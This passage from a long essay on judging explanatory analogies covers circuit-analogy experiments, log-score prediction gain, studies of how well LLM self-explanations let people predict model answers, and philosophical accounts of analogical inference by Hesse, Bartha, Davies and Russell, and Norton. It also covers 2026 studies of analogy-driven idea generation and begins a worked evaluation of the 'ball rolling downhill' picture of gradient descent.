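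The second experiment avoided this problem by teaching the analogies. Eighteen students from the Boston area read a one-page introduction that explained Ohm's law and one of three analogies. Seven read about a crowd of mice running down a corridor through gates, urged on by a loudspeaker that stood for the battery. Six read about water driven by a pump, and five about water from a reservoir. All had to solve at least four of five simple problems with Ohm's law before going on to the four circuits. They judged these circuits first by comparison with the simple circuit and then on numerical scales.

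Gentner and Gentner's two main predictions were that the crowd group would do best on parallel resistors and that the reservoir group would do best on combinations of batteries.

| Answer given | Crowd | Pump | Reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel resistors: current the same or greater (comparison) | 93% | 58% | 70% |
| Parallel resistors: current greater (scales) | 71% | 50% | 40% |
| Parallel resistors: voltage the same (comparison) | 86% | 42% | 50% |
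| Parallel batteries: voltage the same (comparison) | 64% | 33% | 40% |
| Parallel batteries: voltage the same (scales) | 86% | 33% | 20% |

The first prediction held up fairly well. The crowd group did significantly better than the two water groups combined in the first and third rows. But the scoring in the first row is lenient, since "the same" counts as correct when the right answer is "greater". Under the stricter scoring in the second row, the crowd group still did better, but not significantly.

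The second prediction failed. The reservoir group did no better than the others on parallel batteries, and the crowd group did significantly better than both water groups on the scales. Gentner and Gentner found that the reservoir had not helped because the students understood the sources poorly. Asked how doubling the tanks, pumps or loudspeakers would affect the flow, the three groups were right 35, 42 and 32 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among three answers. In later interviews, even college-educated people thought that water leaves the tank in a strong flow and weakens as it goes along the pipe, and they made the same mistake about current. Gentner and Gentner also suspected that a single page of instruction was too little to make everyone adopt the new model.

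Not knowing how water behaves can explain why the reservoir group gained nothing, but not why the crowd group did so well with batteries. The crowd group understood two loudspeakers no better than the reservoir group understood two tanks, so they probably did not get their answers by thinking about the mice. The 86 per cent on the scales is only six people out of seven, and chance may be enough to explain it.

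Together, the experiments give moderate support to the view that people reason with analogies. People who used the crowd analogy did better on resistor problems, whether they had chosen it or been taught it, and they would not have done so if the analogy had only given them vocabulary. The samples were very small, though. Readers also can't learn from an analogy if they don't understand its source.

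### From a comparison to a list of predictions

An evaluator can apply the same approach to any analogy, starting by writing down the questions and the answers the analogy supports before looking up the correct answers. Because Gentner and Gentner made their prediction about batteries in advance, anyone can see that it failed. Had they looked at the results first, they could easily have found a reason why mice should help with batteries, such as that two loudspeakers side by side perhaps drive the mice no harder than one.

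Next, the evaluator removes the predictions that readers would make without the analogy. "More current with two batteries in series" should go, because readers can already get it from the beginner's rule. "Exactly twice as much current" can stay, because the amount follows from the stacked tanks but not from the rule. The safest way to find out what readers already expect is to put the questions to people who haven't seen the analogy.

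In the third step, the opposite-result test, the evaluator imagines the opposite result for each remaining prediction and asks whether the same words would have explained it equally well.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the reasoning behind this test in the essay *Fake Explanations*. In a science joke he retells, a physics teacher shows students a metal plate beside a hot radiator. The side next to the radiator feels cool and the far side feels warm. The students suggest convection or strange metals in the plate, but the teacher had turned the plate around before they came in.

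Yudkowsky imagines a student who answers, "because of heat conduction". Heat conduction normally leads people to expect the side of the plate near the radiator to be warmer. If the student can also use it to explain why that side is cooler, the phrase predicts nothing, and "because of magic" would do just as well. He writes, "if you are equally good at explaining any outcome, you have zero knowledge". A student who measured the plate at several points and knew the equation for the spread of heat could have worked out that someone had turned it, and roughly when.

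One reader objected that heat conduction differs from magic because it has a real mechanism with equations behind it. Someone replied that the phrase can bring real equations to mind for a person who knows them, but that this person should immediately see that the equations don't predict a warmer far side. The phrase can therefore have content for a physicist that it lacks for the student who blurted it out.

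Popper had already complained about theories that fit every case. Yudkowsky uses probability to explain what is wrong with them. The probabilities a person gives to all the possible outcomes can't add up to more than 100 per cent, so anyone who allows for every outcome has to give each a small share. *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* compares this to dividing up a lump of clay. An explainer can avoid this limit only by waiting for the result and then claiming to have expected it.

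The water comparison can predict the answer to one question about a circuit but not to another. Suppose a chatbot says only that a resistor is like a narrow stretch of pipe. If adding a second resistor in parallel increases the current, a defender can say that the water has another way through. If it reduces the current, the defender can say that the water has another obstacle to overcome. The comparison predicts nothing about parallel resistors until the writer adds that each narrow pipe runs directly from the same full tank. It does predict what a higher-voltage battery will do, provided the writer has said that voltage corresponds to the height of the water. Raising the height has to increase the flow, so the same mapping can't be used to explain a decrease.

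A writer can always rescue an analogy by adding an assumption, so the evaluator should allow only what was in the mapping before the result was known. The prediction passes the test if explaining the opposite result requires adding a correspondence or changing the meaning of an existing one.

### Prediction gain

The predictions that remain can now be scored. The simplest score is the share of right answers, but it treats a lucky guess and a well-founded answer alike. A better method is to have readers divide 100 per cent among the possible answers, once before they see the analogy and once after. Prediction gain is the average improvement in their logarithmic score. For one question,

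gain = log₂(probability given to the right answer after ÷ probability given to it before).

The unit is the bit. Doubling the probability of the right answer gains one bit, and halving it loses one.

Suppose a hypothetical reader who knows nothing about circuits faces four questions, each with the possible answers "greater", "equal" and "less". Before reading an analogy, the reader gives each answer a probability of 1/3. Afterwards, the reader gives one answer to each question a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. If the favoured answer is right, the gain is log₂(0.8 ÷ 1/3) = 1.26 bits. If it is wrong, the right answer had a probability of only 0.1, so the gain is log₂(0.1 ÷ 1/3) = −1.74 bits. A reader who is right twice and wrong twice has an average gain of −0.24 bits per question.

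With the analogy, this reader got two of four answers right, compared with the one in three expected from guessing. The prediction gain is still negative because the reader was 80 per cent sure and right only half the time. A more cautious reader who gave the favoured answers a probability of 0.5 and the others 0.25 would have gained 0.08 bits from the same four answers. Prediction gain therefore measures both what readers learn to predict and whether they know how far to trust it.

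If readers notice that a hollow analogy gives them nothing to go on, they leave every probability at 1/3 and the analogy scores exactly 0. If each reader instead becomes 80 per cent sure of an answer chosen more or less at random, a third of them gain 1.26 bits and the rest lose 1.74, for an average of −0.74. A misleading analogy also gives a negative score, but its readers tend to agree on the same wrong answer, while readers who have each found their own meaning in a hollow analogy disagree.

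Yudkowsky gives two reasons for using the logarithm. One is that it rewards honesty. Suppose a light flashes red 60 per cent of the time and blue and green 20 per cent each, and a player's score for each flash is the probability they gave to the colour that came up. An honest player averages 0.44 per flash, but a player who always puts 100 per cent on red averages 0.60. Under the logarithmic rule, players do best on average by stating what they believe. Some other rules, such as one based on squared errors, share this property.

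The second reason is that the total doesn't depend on how the questions are divided up, so an evaluator can't improve an analogy's total by splitting one prediction into two. A player who gives one event a probability of 60 per cent, and a second event 25 per cent if the first occurs, has given the pair 15 per cent. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so scoring the events separately or together gives the same result.

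The rule also gives a correct prediction a higher score if it is more precise. Yudkowsky compares three theories about a number between 0 and 99 that turns out to be 51. One puts 90 per cent probability on 51, another spreads 90 per cent over the fifties, and the third puts 90 per cent on the numbers below ten. The first theory gains about 6.5 bits compared with giving every number an equal chance, and the second gains 3.2. The third, a kind of theory he calls worse than ignorance, loses 3.2 bits.

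The main practical drawback is that anyone who gives the right answer a probability of zero scores minus infinity, which makes the group's average minus infinity too. Evaluators can avoid this by setting a minimum probability for each answer, say 1 per cent. They should also report the share of right answers, to show whether a few overconfident readers account for a poor result.

### Predicting a language model's answers

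Researchers who study language models have developed a similar method to judge how well models explain their own answers. An explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it lets people predict how the model will answer altered questions. If a model's explanation is that eagles can fly because all birds can, people will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled them. The altered questions serve the same purpose as Woodward's what-if questions.

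*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to apply this to free-form explanations, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On yes-or-no questions, what people inferred from the explanations matched the models' actual answers about 80 per cent of the time. In one mismatch, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, then denied that it is hard to find pork belly there. The most important finding for anyone judging analogies was that how plausible people found an explanation was almost unrelated to how accurately it let them predict the model's answers, with a correlation of about 0.02.

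Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people could predict without the explanations, so the 80 per cent does not show how much the explanations improved prediction. Later researchers added this comparison. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) divides it into two phases. The predictor first sees the original question and answer, then the explanation as well.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people went through both phases with explanations from GPT-4. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, although their confidence rose much more. The explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that people could apply to the new question, but they sometimes misled people. One participant thought a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs settled how the model would answer about police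 officers. The language models that Hong and Roth used as stand-ins for people improved far more, by about 15 percentage points for the stronger one and 30 for the weaker, so a gain measured on a model is a poor guide to the gain for a person.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result with 18 newer models and 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease and income. Five language models, some of them among the 18, made the predictions. Mayne and colleagues divide the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement possible, so a rise from 80 to 85 per cent counts as a quarter. The explanations achieved between 11 and 37 per cent of the possible improvement. Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

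They also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the figure fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. Mayne and colleagues treat the difference as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But the drop was small, which suggests that most of the benefit came from having any sensible explanation. Readers of an analogy might likewise improve just because they spent another minute on the subject. A fair test should therefore include a second group that reads a plain explanation of the same length.

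An explanation can also mention all the right things and still support no predictions. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) edited prompts to find the causes of odd model behaviour. Google's model Gemma, for example, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts when its parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers then tested three tools that translate a model's internal activity into a readable form. None of them helped another AI system to predict which edits would change the behaviour. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature that an edit changed and the behaviour, which are the objects in structure-mapping terms. But when the researchers checked one tool for the causal relation between the two, it stated that relation in only 0.6 per cent of the cases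 where it existed.

Some questions don't fairly test an explanation because they depend on facts the reader doesn't know. Chen and colleagues describe a model that says a monkey would not outlive a human, and gives the two lifespans. A reader who is then asked whether the model thinks turtles outlive sharks knows to compare lifespans, but not which lifespans the model would use. Chen and colleagues therefore let people answer that an explanation implied nothing about a question. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to longer texts. Explanations helped people predict how a model would summarise news, but left much more room for improvement when the model gave medical suggestions. The researchers concluded that the method may suit tasks that depend on skill better than those that depend on knowledge.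 If a question about an analogy depends on a fact about the target that the reader has never learned, a wrong answer is weak evidence against the analogy.

These percentages don't carry over to analogies, because the studies measure how well people predict a model's behavior, not how well they understand a subject. If a model that is consistently wrong about electricity explained itself perfectly, a reader would predict every one of its mistakes. Predictions made from an analogy about circuits have to be checked against how circuits actually behave.

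### Can a qualitative analogy be scored?

Many good analogies involve no numbers, but they can still be scored in bits because the score uses the reader's probabilities. The predictions can be as simple as "greater", "equal" or "less". For example, Gentner and Gentner's students needed no arithmetic to say that a second gate lets more mice through.

Qualitative predictions can also be detailed. In *How people construct mental models*, Collins and Gentner argue that analogies let people build a model they can "run" in their heads. People carry over rules from the source about which state can follow which. In one analysis the paper describes, a ball partway up a looping track can go on or slide back, and further round it can go on or fall off. You can list these possibilities without calculating the ball's speed, and the list rules out everything else.

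Their main example is evaporation. Some people think of water molecules as popcorn, which leaves the pan when it gets hot enough, and others think of them as rockets, which escape only if they go up fast enough. If a person with either picture also believes that all the molecules in a puddle have the same speed or temperature, then either all of them can escape or none can, and a puddle well below boiling point should never dry. If the speeds vary, a few fast molecules can always escape, so the puddle should dry slowly. It should also cool, because the slower molecules stay behind. Whether the puddle dries and whether it cools are qualitative questions with definite answers, and a reader can give each answer a probability.

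The objection has some force when no one knows the right answers. If someone compares the spread of AI to the spread of electricity in factories, an evaluator can write down what the comparison predicts for the next ten years but has to wait to score those predictions. The evaluator can still use the opposite-result test in the meantime, because it only requires imagining the other outcome.

A more serious difficulty is that the result depends on the choice of questions. A water analogy will do well on a test mostly about batteries and badly on one mostly about resistors, so neither result measures how good the analogy is in general. Whoever writes the questions should know the subject and what readers need to do with it, and should not have seen the analogy. Even then, a gain of 0.5 bits on one set of questions can't be compared with the same gain on another. The measure works best for comparing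 two explanations of the same thing, given to similar readers who answer the same questions.

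## Deciding which predictions the comparison supports

Comparing carbon dioxide in the air to water in a bathtub gives a reader many candidate inferences, including these:

- The level will rise for as long as more flows in than out.
- Once the water reaches the rim, the level will stop rising and the rest will spill over.
- If someone turns off the tap and leaves the drain open, the bath will be empty within minutes.

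All three are true of bathtubs, but the comparison doesn't support them equally as predictions about the air. The level rises because whatever flows in stays there until it flows out, and this is as true of carbon dioxide as of water. The prediction about minutes conflicts with a known difference, since the atmosphere responds over decades. The prediction about spilling over depends on the bath's rim, and the air has nothing that corresponds to it.

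An evaluator can save work by identifying which predictions the comparison supports before testing any of them. This also gives the evaluator some basis for judgment when no test is possible.

### Why counting similarities is not enough

The simplest method is to count shared properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, there is a 90 per cent chance that they agree in any other. But there is no fixed way to count properties. Having moons could be one similarity between two planets, or several if the moons also have similar sizes and orbits. People who present an analogy also choose which properties to list, so those properties are not a random sample.

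Some similarities have no bearing on the prediction. The philosopher Peter Achinstein matched "has the same colour as", applied to swans, with "is congruent with", applied to line segments. The two relations have the same logical properties. For example, if one swan has the same colour as a second, and the second has the same colour as a third, then the first has the same colour as the third, and congruence works the same way. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent lines to be found in groups. Systematicity alone won't exclude this inference, because the two structures do match.

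### Hesse's conditions

In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogies in two columns, one for the source and one for the target. She called similarities between the columns horizontal relations and connections within a column vertical relations. Reid's argument for life on other planets has many horizontal relations but no vertical ones, because he lists similarities without saying which, if any, make life possible on earth.

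Hesse required three things of an analogical argument in science. The source and target must share observable properties. The vertical relations, which connect properties within the source, must be causal "in some acceptable scientific sense", and there must be no compelling reason to deny that similar causes operate in the target. Finally, the known differences between the source and target, called the negative analogy, must not include any essential property or causal relation of the source.

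Each condition excludes some good arguments. Norton objects in *The Material Theory of Induction* that requiring observable similarities undervalues the fruitful analogy between gravity and electrical force, which rests on a shared mathematical law. The causal condition excludes Benjamin Franklin's prediction about lightning. In 1749 he listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, such as its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he expected it to attract lightning too, though he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed metal.

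The ban on essential differences is the most useful condition but also the hardest to apply. Physicists once compared heat to a fluid, and Hesse held that the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluids. Yet the comparison still works for predicting how fast heat passes through a wall, because none of the heat turns into work. It fails for a steam engine, which does turn some heat into work. Whether a difference is essential depends on the prediction, so an evaluator has to judge each prediction separately.

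### Causes that count against a prediction

Experiments suggest that people already pay attention to causes when they judge such inferences. In *Structural Alignment in Induction and Similarity* (1996), the psychologist Mary Lassaline described pairs of imaginary animals and asked people how similar the two animals were and how likely the second was to have a property of the first. Adding a shared feature raised both ratings. Telling people that a shared feature caused the property in the first animal strengthened the inference without making the animals seem more similar.

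Hee Seung Lee and Keith Holyoak's *The Role of Causal Models in Analogical Inference* (2008) also tested causes that prevent an effect. One animal in the study had dry, flaky skin, muscular forearms, a weak immune system and blocked oil glands. Participants learned that the skin and forearms tended to produce the blocked glands and that the weak immune system tended to prevent them, then judged whether other animals would have blocked glands. An animal with all three causes seemed more similar to the original than one with only the skin and forearms, but they thought it less likely to have blocked glands. A third experiment extended the result to analogies between different subjects.

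The readers were right, given what Lee and Holyoak had told them. In real cases, someone first has to find out what causes what, and the experiments did not test that step. The readers' reasoning also applies to the search for life on Mars. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple organisms might live on Mars, which is also cold. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it was less like Antarctica, but the inference to life at that time is stronger because cold hinders life. An evaluator should mark each similarity and difference as helping the predicted outcome, hindering it or making no difference to it.

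### Bartha's articulation model

Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009) proposes a more flexible version of Hesse's approach, called the articulation model, with two requirements. The first, prior association, is that the person making the argument must state a clear link, within the source, between the known similarities and the feature they want to carry over. The link can be a cause, but also a proof, an explanation, a function or a statistical correlation. The second, potential for generalisation, is that there must be no compelling reason to think the same kind of link could not hold in the target.

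Bartha (2020) illustrates this with geometry in *Norton's material theory of analogy*. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, of all boxes with a given total length of edges, the cube should have the largest volume. We can begin to judge this prediction by looking at the proof for rectangles. If the sides are *x* and *y*, a fixed perimeter means *x* + *y* equals some constant *c*. The area is then *x*(*c* − *x*). By calculus, this is largest when *x* = *c*/2, which makes the sides equal.

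The proof uses a formula for the area, a formula for the perimeter, the fact that the perimeter is fixed, and a method for finding a maximum. Boxes have a counterpart for each, so the conclusion is plausible whether or not rectangles look like boxes. Here the proof carries over completely. If one edge of the box stays fixed, the other two form a rectangle with a fixed perimeter, so they should be equal, and the same is true of any other pair.

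To apply the test, the evaluator lists the critical factors, which are the features of the source that the link depends on. At least one must have a known counterpart in the target, and none may be known to lack one. The bathtub prediction about a rising level depends on an inflow, an outflow and the fact that water doesn't vanish, all of which have counterparts. The prediction about spilling over fails the test because the rim is a critical factor and has no counterpart.

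The test's weakness is that predictions pass more easily when the person applying it knows less about the target. If the subject is obscure, a prediction can pass because nobody has looked for the missing counterparts that would block it. Bartha limits this problem by claiming only that passing predictions are worth investigating.

### Davies and Russell's determination rules

In 1987 Todd Davies and Stuart Russell asked what a person would have to know for an analogical inference to be deductively valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Knowing a general law would be enough, but it would make the analogy pointless, because if everything with property P has property Q, and the target has P, then the target has Q whatever the source is like.

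Davies and Russell found something weaker that is still enough. A determination rule says that P settles whether a thing has Q, without saying which way it settles it. In logical notation, where ∀*x* means "for every *x*", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not", the simplest case is

∀*x*(P(*x*) → Q(*x*)) ∨ ∀*x*(P(*x*) → ¬Q(*x*)).

Suppose the rule is that either everything with P has Q or nothing with P has Q. If the source has both P and Q, that rules out the second possibility, so everything with P has Q. If the target has P, it must then have Q too. The inference is valid, and it needs the source because the rule alone doesn't determine which possibility is true.

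More generally, Q can be any quantity that depends on several factors, written Q = F(P₁, …, Pₘ). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts one of Davies and Russell's examples, in which the value of a used car to a particular buyer depends on its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. If one car is worth $9,000 to the buyer, another car that matches it on all six factors is worth $9,000 too. The buyer can infer this without knowing the formula F. The inference remains valid if the list includes a factor that makes no difference, such as colour for a buyer who doesn't care, but not if it leaves out one that matters. A longer list is therefore safer, but fewer cars will match on everything in it.

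Researchers who test a drug on animals rarely have a determination rule. They don't know everything that affects how the drug works, and they run the tests partly to discover effects that no theory predicts. Establishing a rule would take at least as much evidence as justifying the original inference.

Explanatory analogies have another problem, because a pipe and a wire share the form of a law rather than values, as two cars do. The pressure difference along a pipe equals the rate of flow times a constant, and the voltage along a wire equals the current times the wire's resistance. Anyone who knows both laws can validly infer that doubling the voltage doubles the current, but the law for wires implies this on its own. A determination rule is still useful for finding gaps, because asking what would have to settle the outcome, and whether source and target agree on it, often exposes an unstated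 assumption.

### Norton's material theory

Norton thinks the search for a general test is a mistake. In deductive logic, "if A then B; A; therefore B" is valid in every subject. But the rules for analogy need vague terms such as "essential" and "closely connected", and each attempt to make them more precise leaves cases that someone has to settle by intuition. Demanding a causal link doesn't solve the problem either. The moon's dark areas look like seas, and water causes seas on earth, but the dark areas contain no water. Physicists expected light waves to need a medium, as sound and water waves do, but found none.

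According to Norton's material theory, an analogical inference is justified by particular facts rather than by its general form. He calls such a fact the fact of analogy, and his simplest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Through his telescope, Galileo saw bright points appear in the dark part of the waxing moon and grow until they joined the bright part. On earth, the rising sun lights the peaks of mountains before the plains below, so he concluded that the moon has mountains too.

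The fact of analogy here is that straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows in both places. It also allowed Galileo to calculate heights. A ray that grazes the moon at the edge of the sunlit part continues in a straight line until it hits a peak at distance *d*. The moon's radius *R* and the distance *d* are the short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the long side runs from the moon's centre to the peak. The height of the peak is therefore

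*h* = √(*R*² + *d*²) − *R*.

Galileo saw some peaks light up at a distance of more than a twentieth of the moon's diameter. At exactly a twentieth, *d* is *R*/10 and *h* is about 0.5 per cent of *R*, or roughly five miles. Galileo gave four miles for the highest mountain.

Norton points out that the earth hardly matters to this argument. Galileo could have compared the moon to a head turning towards a lantern, where the light reaches the tip of the nose first. Optics supports the inference, and the comparison with the earth is a convenient way to express it. The inference could still have been wrong, because something other than shadows could have produced the pattern. Galileo speculated that a dense layer around the moon affects light.

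Another of Norton's examples shows why it can be a mistake to ask how good an analogy is overall. In the 1930s physicists compared the nucleus of an atom to a drop of liquid. The volume of a nucleus is proportional to *A*, its number of protons and neutrons, so its surface area is proportional to *A*^(2/3). Physicists assumed, by analogy with surface tension, that an energy proportional to this area holds the nucleus together. Electrical repulsion among its *Z* protons pushes it apart, with an energy proportional to *Z*²/*A*^(1/3). The ratio of the repulsion energy to the surface energy is proportional to *Z*²/*A*, and the model implies that a nucleus becomes unstable when *Z*²/*A* reaches about 42. For the most common kind of uranium it is 92²/238, or about 36, which is close enough to explain why uranium splits easily.

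The physicists John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed serious differences between drops and nuclei. For example, the particles in a nucleus obey quantum mechanics, while molecules in a drop behave much like small balls. They suspected that the analogy was "only very superficial". But they compared the model's predictions with measurements rather than weighing the differences against the similarities. They found that the model was poor at predicting the energy levels of nuclei but good at predicting when they split.

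Norton considers this the right way to assess an analogy. It is good advice for someone who can run the experiment, but it doesn't help anyone decide which predictions to trust before the experiment.

### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts agree about Galileo's mountains but not about the physicists who compared atoms to tuning forks. A vibrating body can produce several frequencies in whole-number ratios, so these physicists looked for such ratios in the light from hydrogen. The table shows each account applied to what people knew at the time.

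| Account | Mountains on the moon | Atoms as tuning forks |
|---|---|---|
| Hesse | Acceptable: the shadows look alike, and raised ground causes them on earth | Acceptable: colour resembles pitch, vibration causes pitch, and nobody knew of an essential difference |
| Bartha | Plausible | Plausible: nobody knew of a missing counterpart |
| Davies and Russell | Valid, if the laws of optics settle where shadows fall | Not valid: nobody knew what settles the frequencies an atom emits |
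| Norton | Supported by optics | Unsupported: only the analogy suggested that atoms vibrate like forks |

Bartha uses the tuning forks to object to Norton. The physicists had a respectable reason to look for whole-number ratios, even though their approach failed, but on Norton's theory they had no reason. Bartha grants that when an analogy succeeds, people nearly always find a fact that covers both source and target. But they often find it at the end of the inquiry, so it can't have justified the inference at the start.

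Archaeologists face the same difficulty with rock art. Among the San people of southern Africa, certain motifs symbolise religious ideas and hallucinations, and archaeologists have suggested that similar motifs in European caves, about 20,000 years old or more, had the same meaning. The claim that humans use these motifs to represent hallucinations is too broad to assume, and Bartha doubts that anyone can state a weaker version that still supports the inference.

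Bartha also thinks Norton holds other theories to a standard that his own doesn't meet. Norton faults the articulation model because it needs judgement at crucial points. But Norton's material theory includes no method for finding the fact of analogy, so finding it also takes judgement. Bartha suggests a compromise in which each field develops its own guidelines for analogies, as archaeologists have begun to do.

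Norton can give a partial answer, because he allows a fact of analogy to be a conjecture that someone considers merely possible. The tuning-fork physicists could then have inferred that whole-number ratios were merely possible, which is not much weaker than Bartha's conclusion that the ratios were worth looking for. Norton and Bartha disagree mainly about whether a general test can help anyone find the promising inferences, and less about how far to trust them. Bartha's test is more practical for an evaluator who has to choose predictions before testing them. Before believing the result, the evaluator should also ask, as Norton does, which facts about the target make it likely.

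### Worth testing and worth believing

"Plausible" can mean that a claim is fairly likely to be true, or only that it deserves investigation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes these meanings, and confusing them causes needless disagreements. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found Reid's argument for life on other planets "suggestive", but Mill dismissed it because people knew so little about the planets. Both could be right if the argument gave astronomers a reason to look for life but no reason to expect it.

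After listing twelve similarities between lightning and electricity, Franklin asked whether lightning was probably attracted to points too, and added, "Let the experiment be made."

The standard theory of evidence gives another reason to doubt that an analogy can make a claim more probable. In that theory, a fact supports a hypothesis if learning the fact raises the probability of the hypothesis, given everything else the person knows. But someone who draws an analogy usually learns nothing new about the source or target. Franklin already knew the twelve properties when he listed them. On this view the analogy gave him no new evidence, though it may have helped him see what his existing evidence suggested. People don't work out everything that follows from what they know, so an analogy can reasonably change their minds. But the change should be small when the link between the known similarities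 and the prediction is only a guess.

A prediction that is probably false can still be worth testing if confirming it would be useful enough to justify the time and money the test takes. An evaluator should therefore record separately whether to test each prediction and how far to rely on it in the meantime.

### Analogies as a source of ideas

Two studies from 2026 measured how well analogies work for generating ideas, a use that doesn't require the analogy to prove anything. In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) asked three language models to solve 50 biomedical research problems. In the analogy condition, a model listed the problem's objects and relations, mapped them to another field, and used the mapping to search that field for methods. In the second condition, it searched other fields for methods without building an analogy.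 In the third, it simply looked for solutions.

A model acting as judge compared each solution with related papers and decided whether anyone had already applied it to the problem.

| Model | Solutions only | Other fields, no analogy | With analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.6% novel | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.8% | 27.2% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.6% | 37.9% | 68.8% |

The analogy condition also produced more varied solutions. On a measure of how many truly different items a set contains, it scored 90 per cent higher than the search of other fields and 173 per cent higher than the plain search.

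Four biomedical AI researchers compared pairs of solutions, one from the analogy condition and one from a plain search of other fields. They found the analogy-based solution more novel 78 per cent of the time, but they called only 67 per cent of the analogy-based solutions reasonable, compared with 86 per cent of the others.

Shen and colleagues then chose one promising idea for each of four further problems and had a coding agent implement it. One problem was to predict the properties of short strands of genetic material used as drugs, where the effect of a motif depends on its position. The AI-generated analogy was to chess, where a piece is worth more on some squares than others. Chess programs keep one table of these values for the opening and another for the endgame, and blend them as the game goes on. The new method blends one set of values for the ends of the strand with another for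 the middle. It beat a comparable simple model in 11 of 12 tests, though more complex models usually did better.

The mapping is loose, because the blend depends on the stage of the game in chess and on position along the strand in the drug. This would be a serious fault in an explanation, but it did no harm here because the researchers judged the method by its predictions and didn't need the analogy to be accurate. The four cases show that some of the ideas work, but not that analogies lead to better methods, since Shen and colleagues didn't implement ideas from the other two conditions for comparison.

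In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) compared 140 people with seven language models at inventing features for ten everyday products. Some had to borrow a property from a randomly chosen source, such as a cactus or a symphony orchestra, and others had to start from an unmet user need. One model rewrote all 2,800 ideas in a uniform style and removed any mention of the source, so that the 1,002 raters would judge the idea and not the analogy.

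Borrowing from a random source raised the average originality of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93 on a five-point scale. It had no significant effect on average for the models, whose ideas were already more original than people's. But when the product and source were in the most distant tenth of pairs, ideas from the two best models tested, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored 0.24 points higher than their ideas that started from a need. The best models are now well ahead of both, so the comparison with people is probably out of date.

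Raters tended to judge more original ideas less feasible (a correlation of −0.74). Among the most original tenth of the ideas that borrowed from a source, people's were as original as the models' but scored 0.81 points lower for usefulness. Liu and colleagues suggest that people's ideas scored lower because people tended to borrow surface features. One person proposed a pickle-inspired desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed. Models more often borrowed a mechanism, as in a car with tiny capsules of brine that seal scratches. Ideas that borrowed structure scored higher for usefulness, whether they came from people or models. However, only one of the researchers rated how structural each idea was, so this explanation needs an independent check.

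### What a hollow analogy is good for

A hollow analogy supports no predictions, but it can still prompt one. Designers working on night-time violence in King's Cross, an entertainment district in Sydney, had been treating it as a crime problem. Comparing the district to a music festival led them to treat the violence as an entertainment problem. The comparison suggests asking what festivals provide that the district lacks, though it doesn't predict what will reduce violence.

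Ding, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *Fluid Transformers and Creative Analogies*, tested this use with the now-obsolete GPT-3. Participants used its analogies to restate design problems. They typically rated the analogies 4 out of 5 for helpfulness, and about 80 per cent of the analogies led to a visible change in how they stated the problem. A researcher had judged beforehand which analogies looked useful, but those judgements did not correlate with how helpful participants found them. If usefulness is this hard to predict, discarding an analogy for being hollow may mean losing a good idea.

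Hollow analogies can still do harm by directing attention to the wrong place. A comparison that shapes a whole research programme can also influence which data people collect, and those data can then seem to confirm it. The remedy is to state the new idea without the analogy and then ask what supports it. For instance, comparing a company to a living body might lead a manager to ask what would run out first if information stopped flowing. If the answer is stock in the warehouse, the evidence for it has to come from the warehouse's records.

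## A worked evaluation: gradient descent as a ball rolling downhill

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss, a measure of its errors on the training data. Gradient descent calculates how steeply the loss changes with each parameter, moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats.

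Language models often explain gradient descent as a journey downhill. In the forum post *GPT Teachers For Dummies*, a custom version of ChatGPT describes someone on a foggy hill looking for the quickest way down to some ice cream. Another common version has a ball instead of a walker: "Gradient descent is like a ball rolling downhill until it comes to rest at the bottom." The question for this evaluation is how the loss will change during training and whether it will settle.

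### The mapping

| Ball on a hillside | Gradient descent |
|---|---|
| position | the parameters |
| height | the loss |
| slope | the gradient |
| gravity pulls the ball down the slope | each update moves the parameters against the gradient |
| bottom of a hollow | a minimum of the loss |
| mass | (nothing) |
| speed | (nothing) |
| friction | (nothing) |
| (nothing) | step size |

The missing mass matters little, since heavy and light balls roll down a slope in much the same way. The missing speed matters more, because a ball's next move depends on how fast it is already going, while gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) avoids this problem by having the reader place the ball at rest, let it roll a little, stop it, and let it roll again. A ball in thick honey would also work, because its speed at any moment depends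 almost entirely on the slope beneath it.

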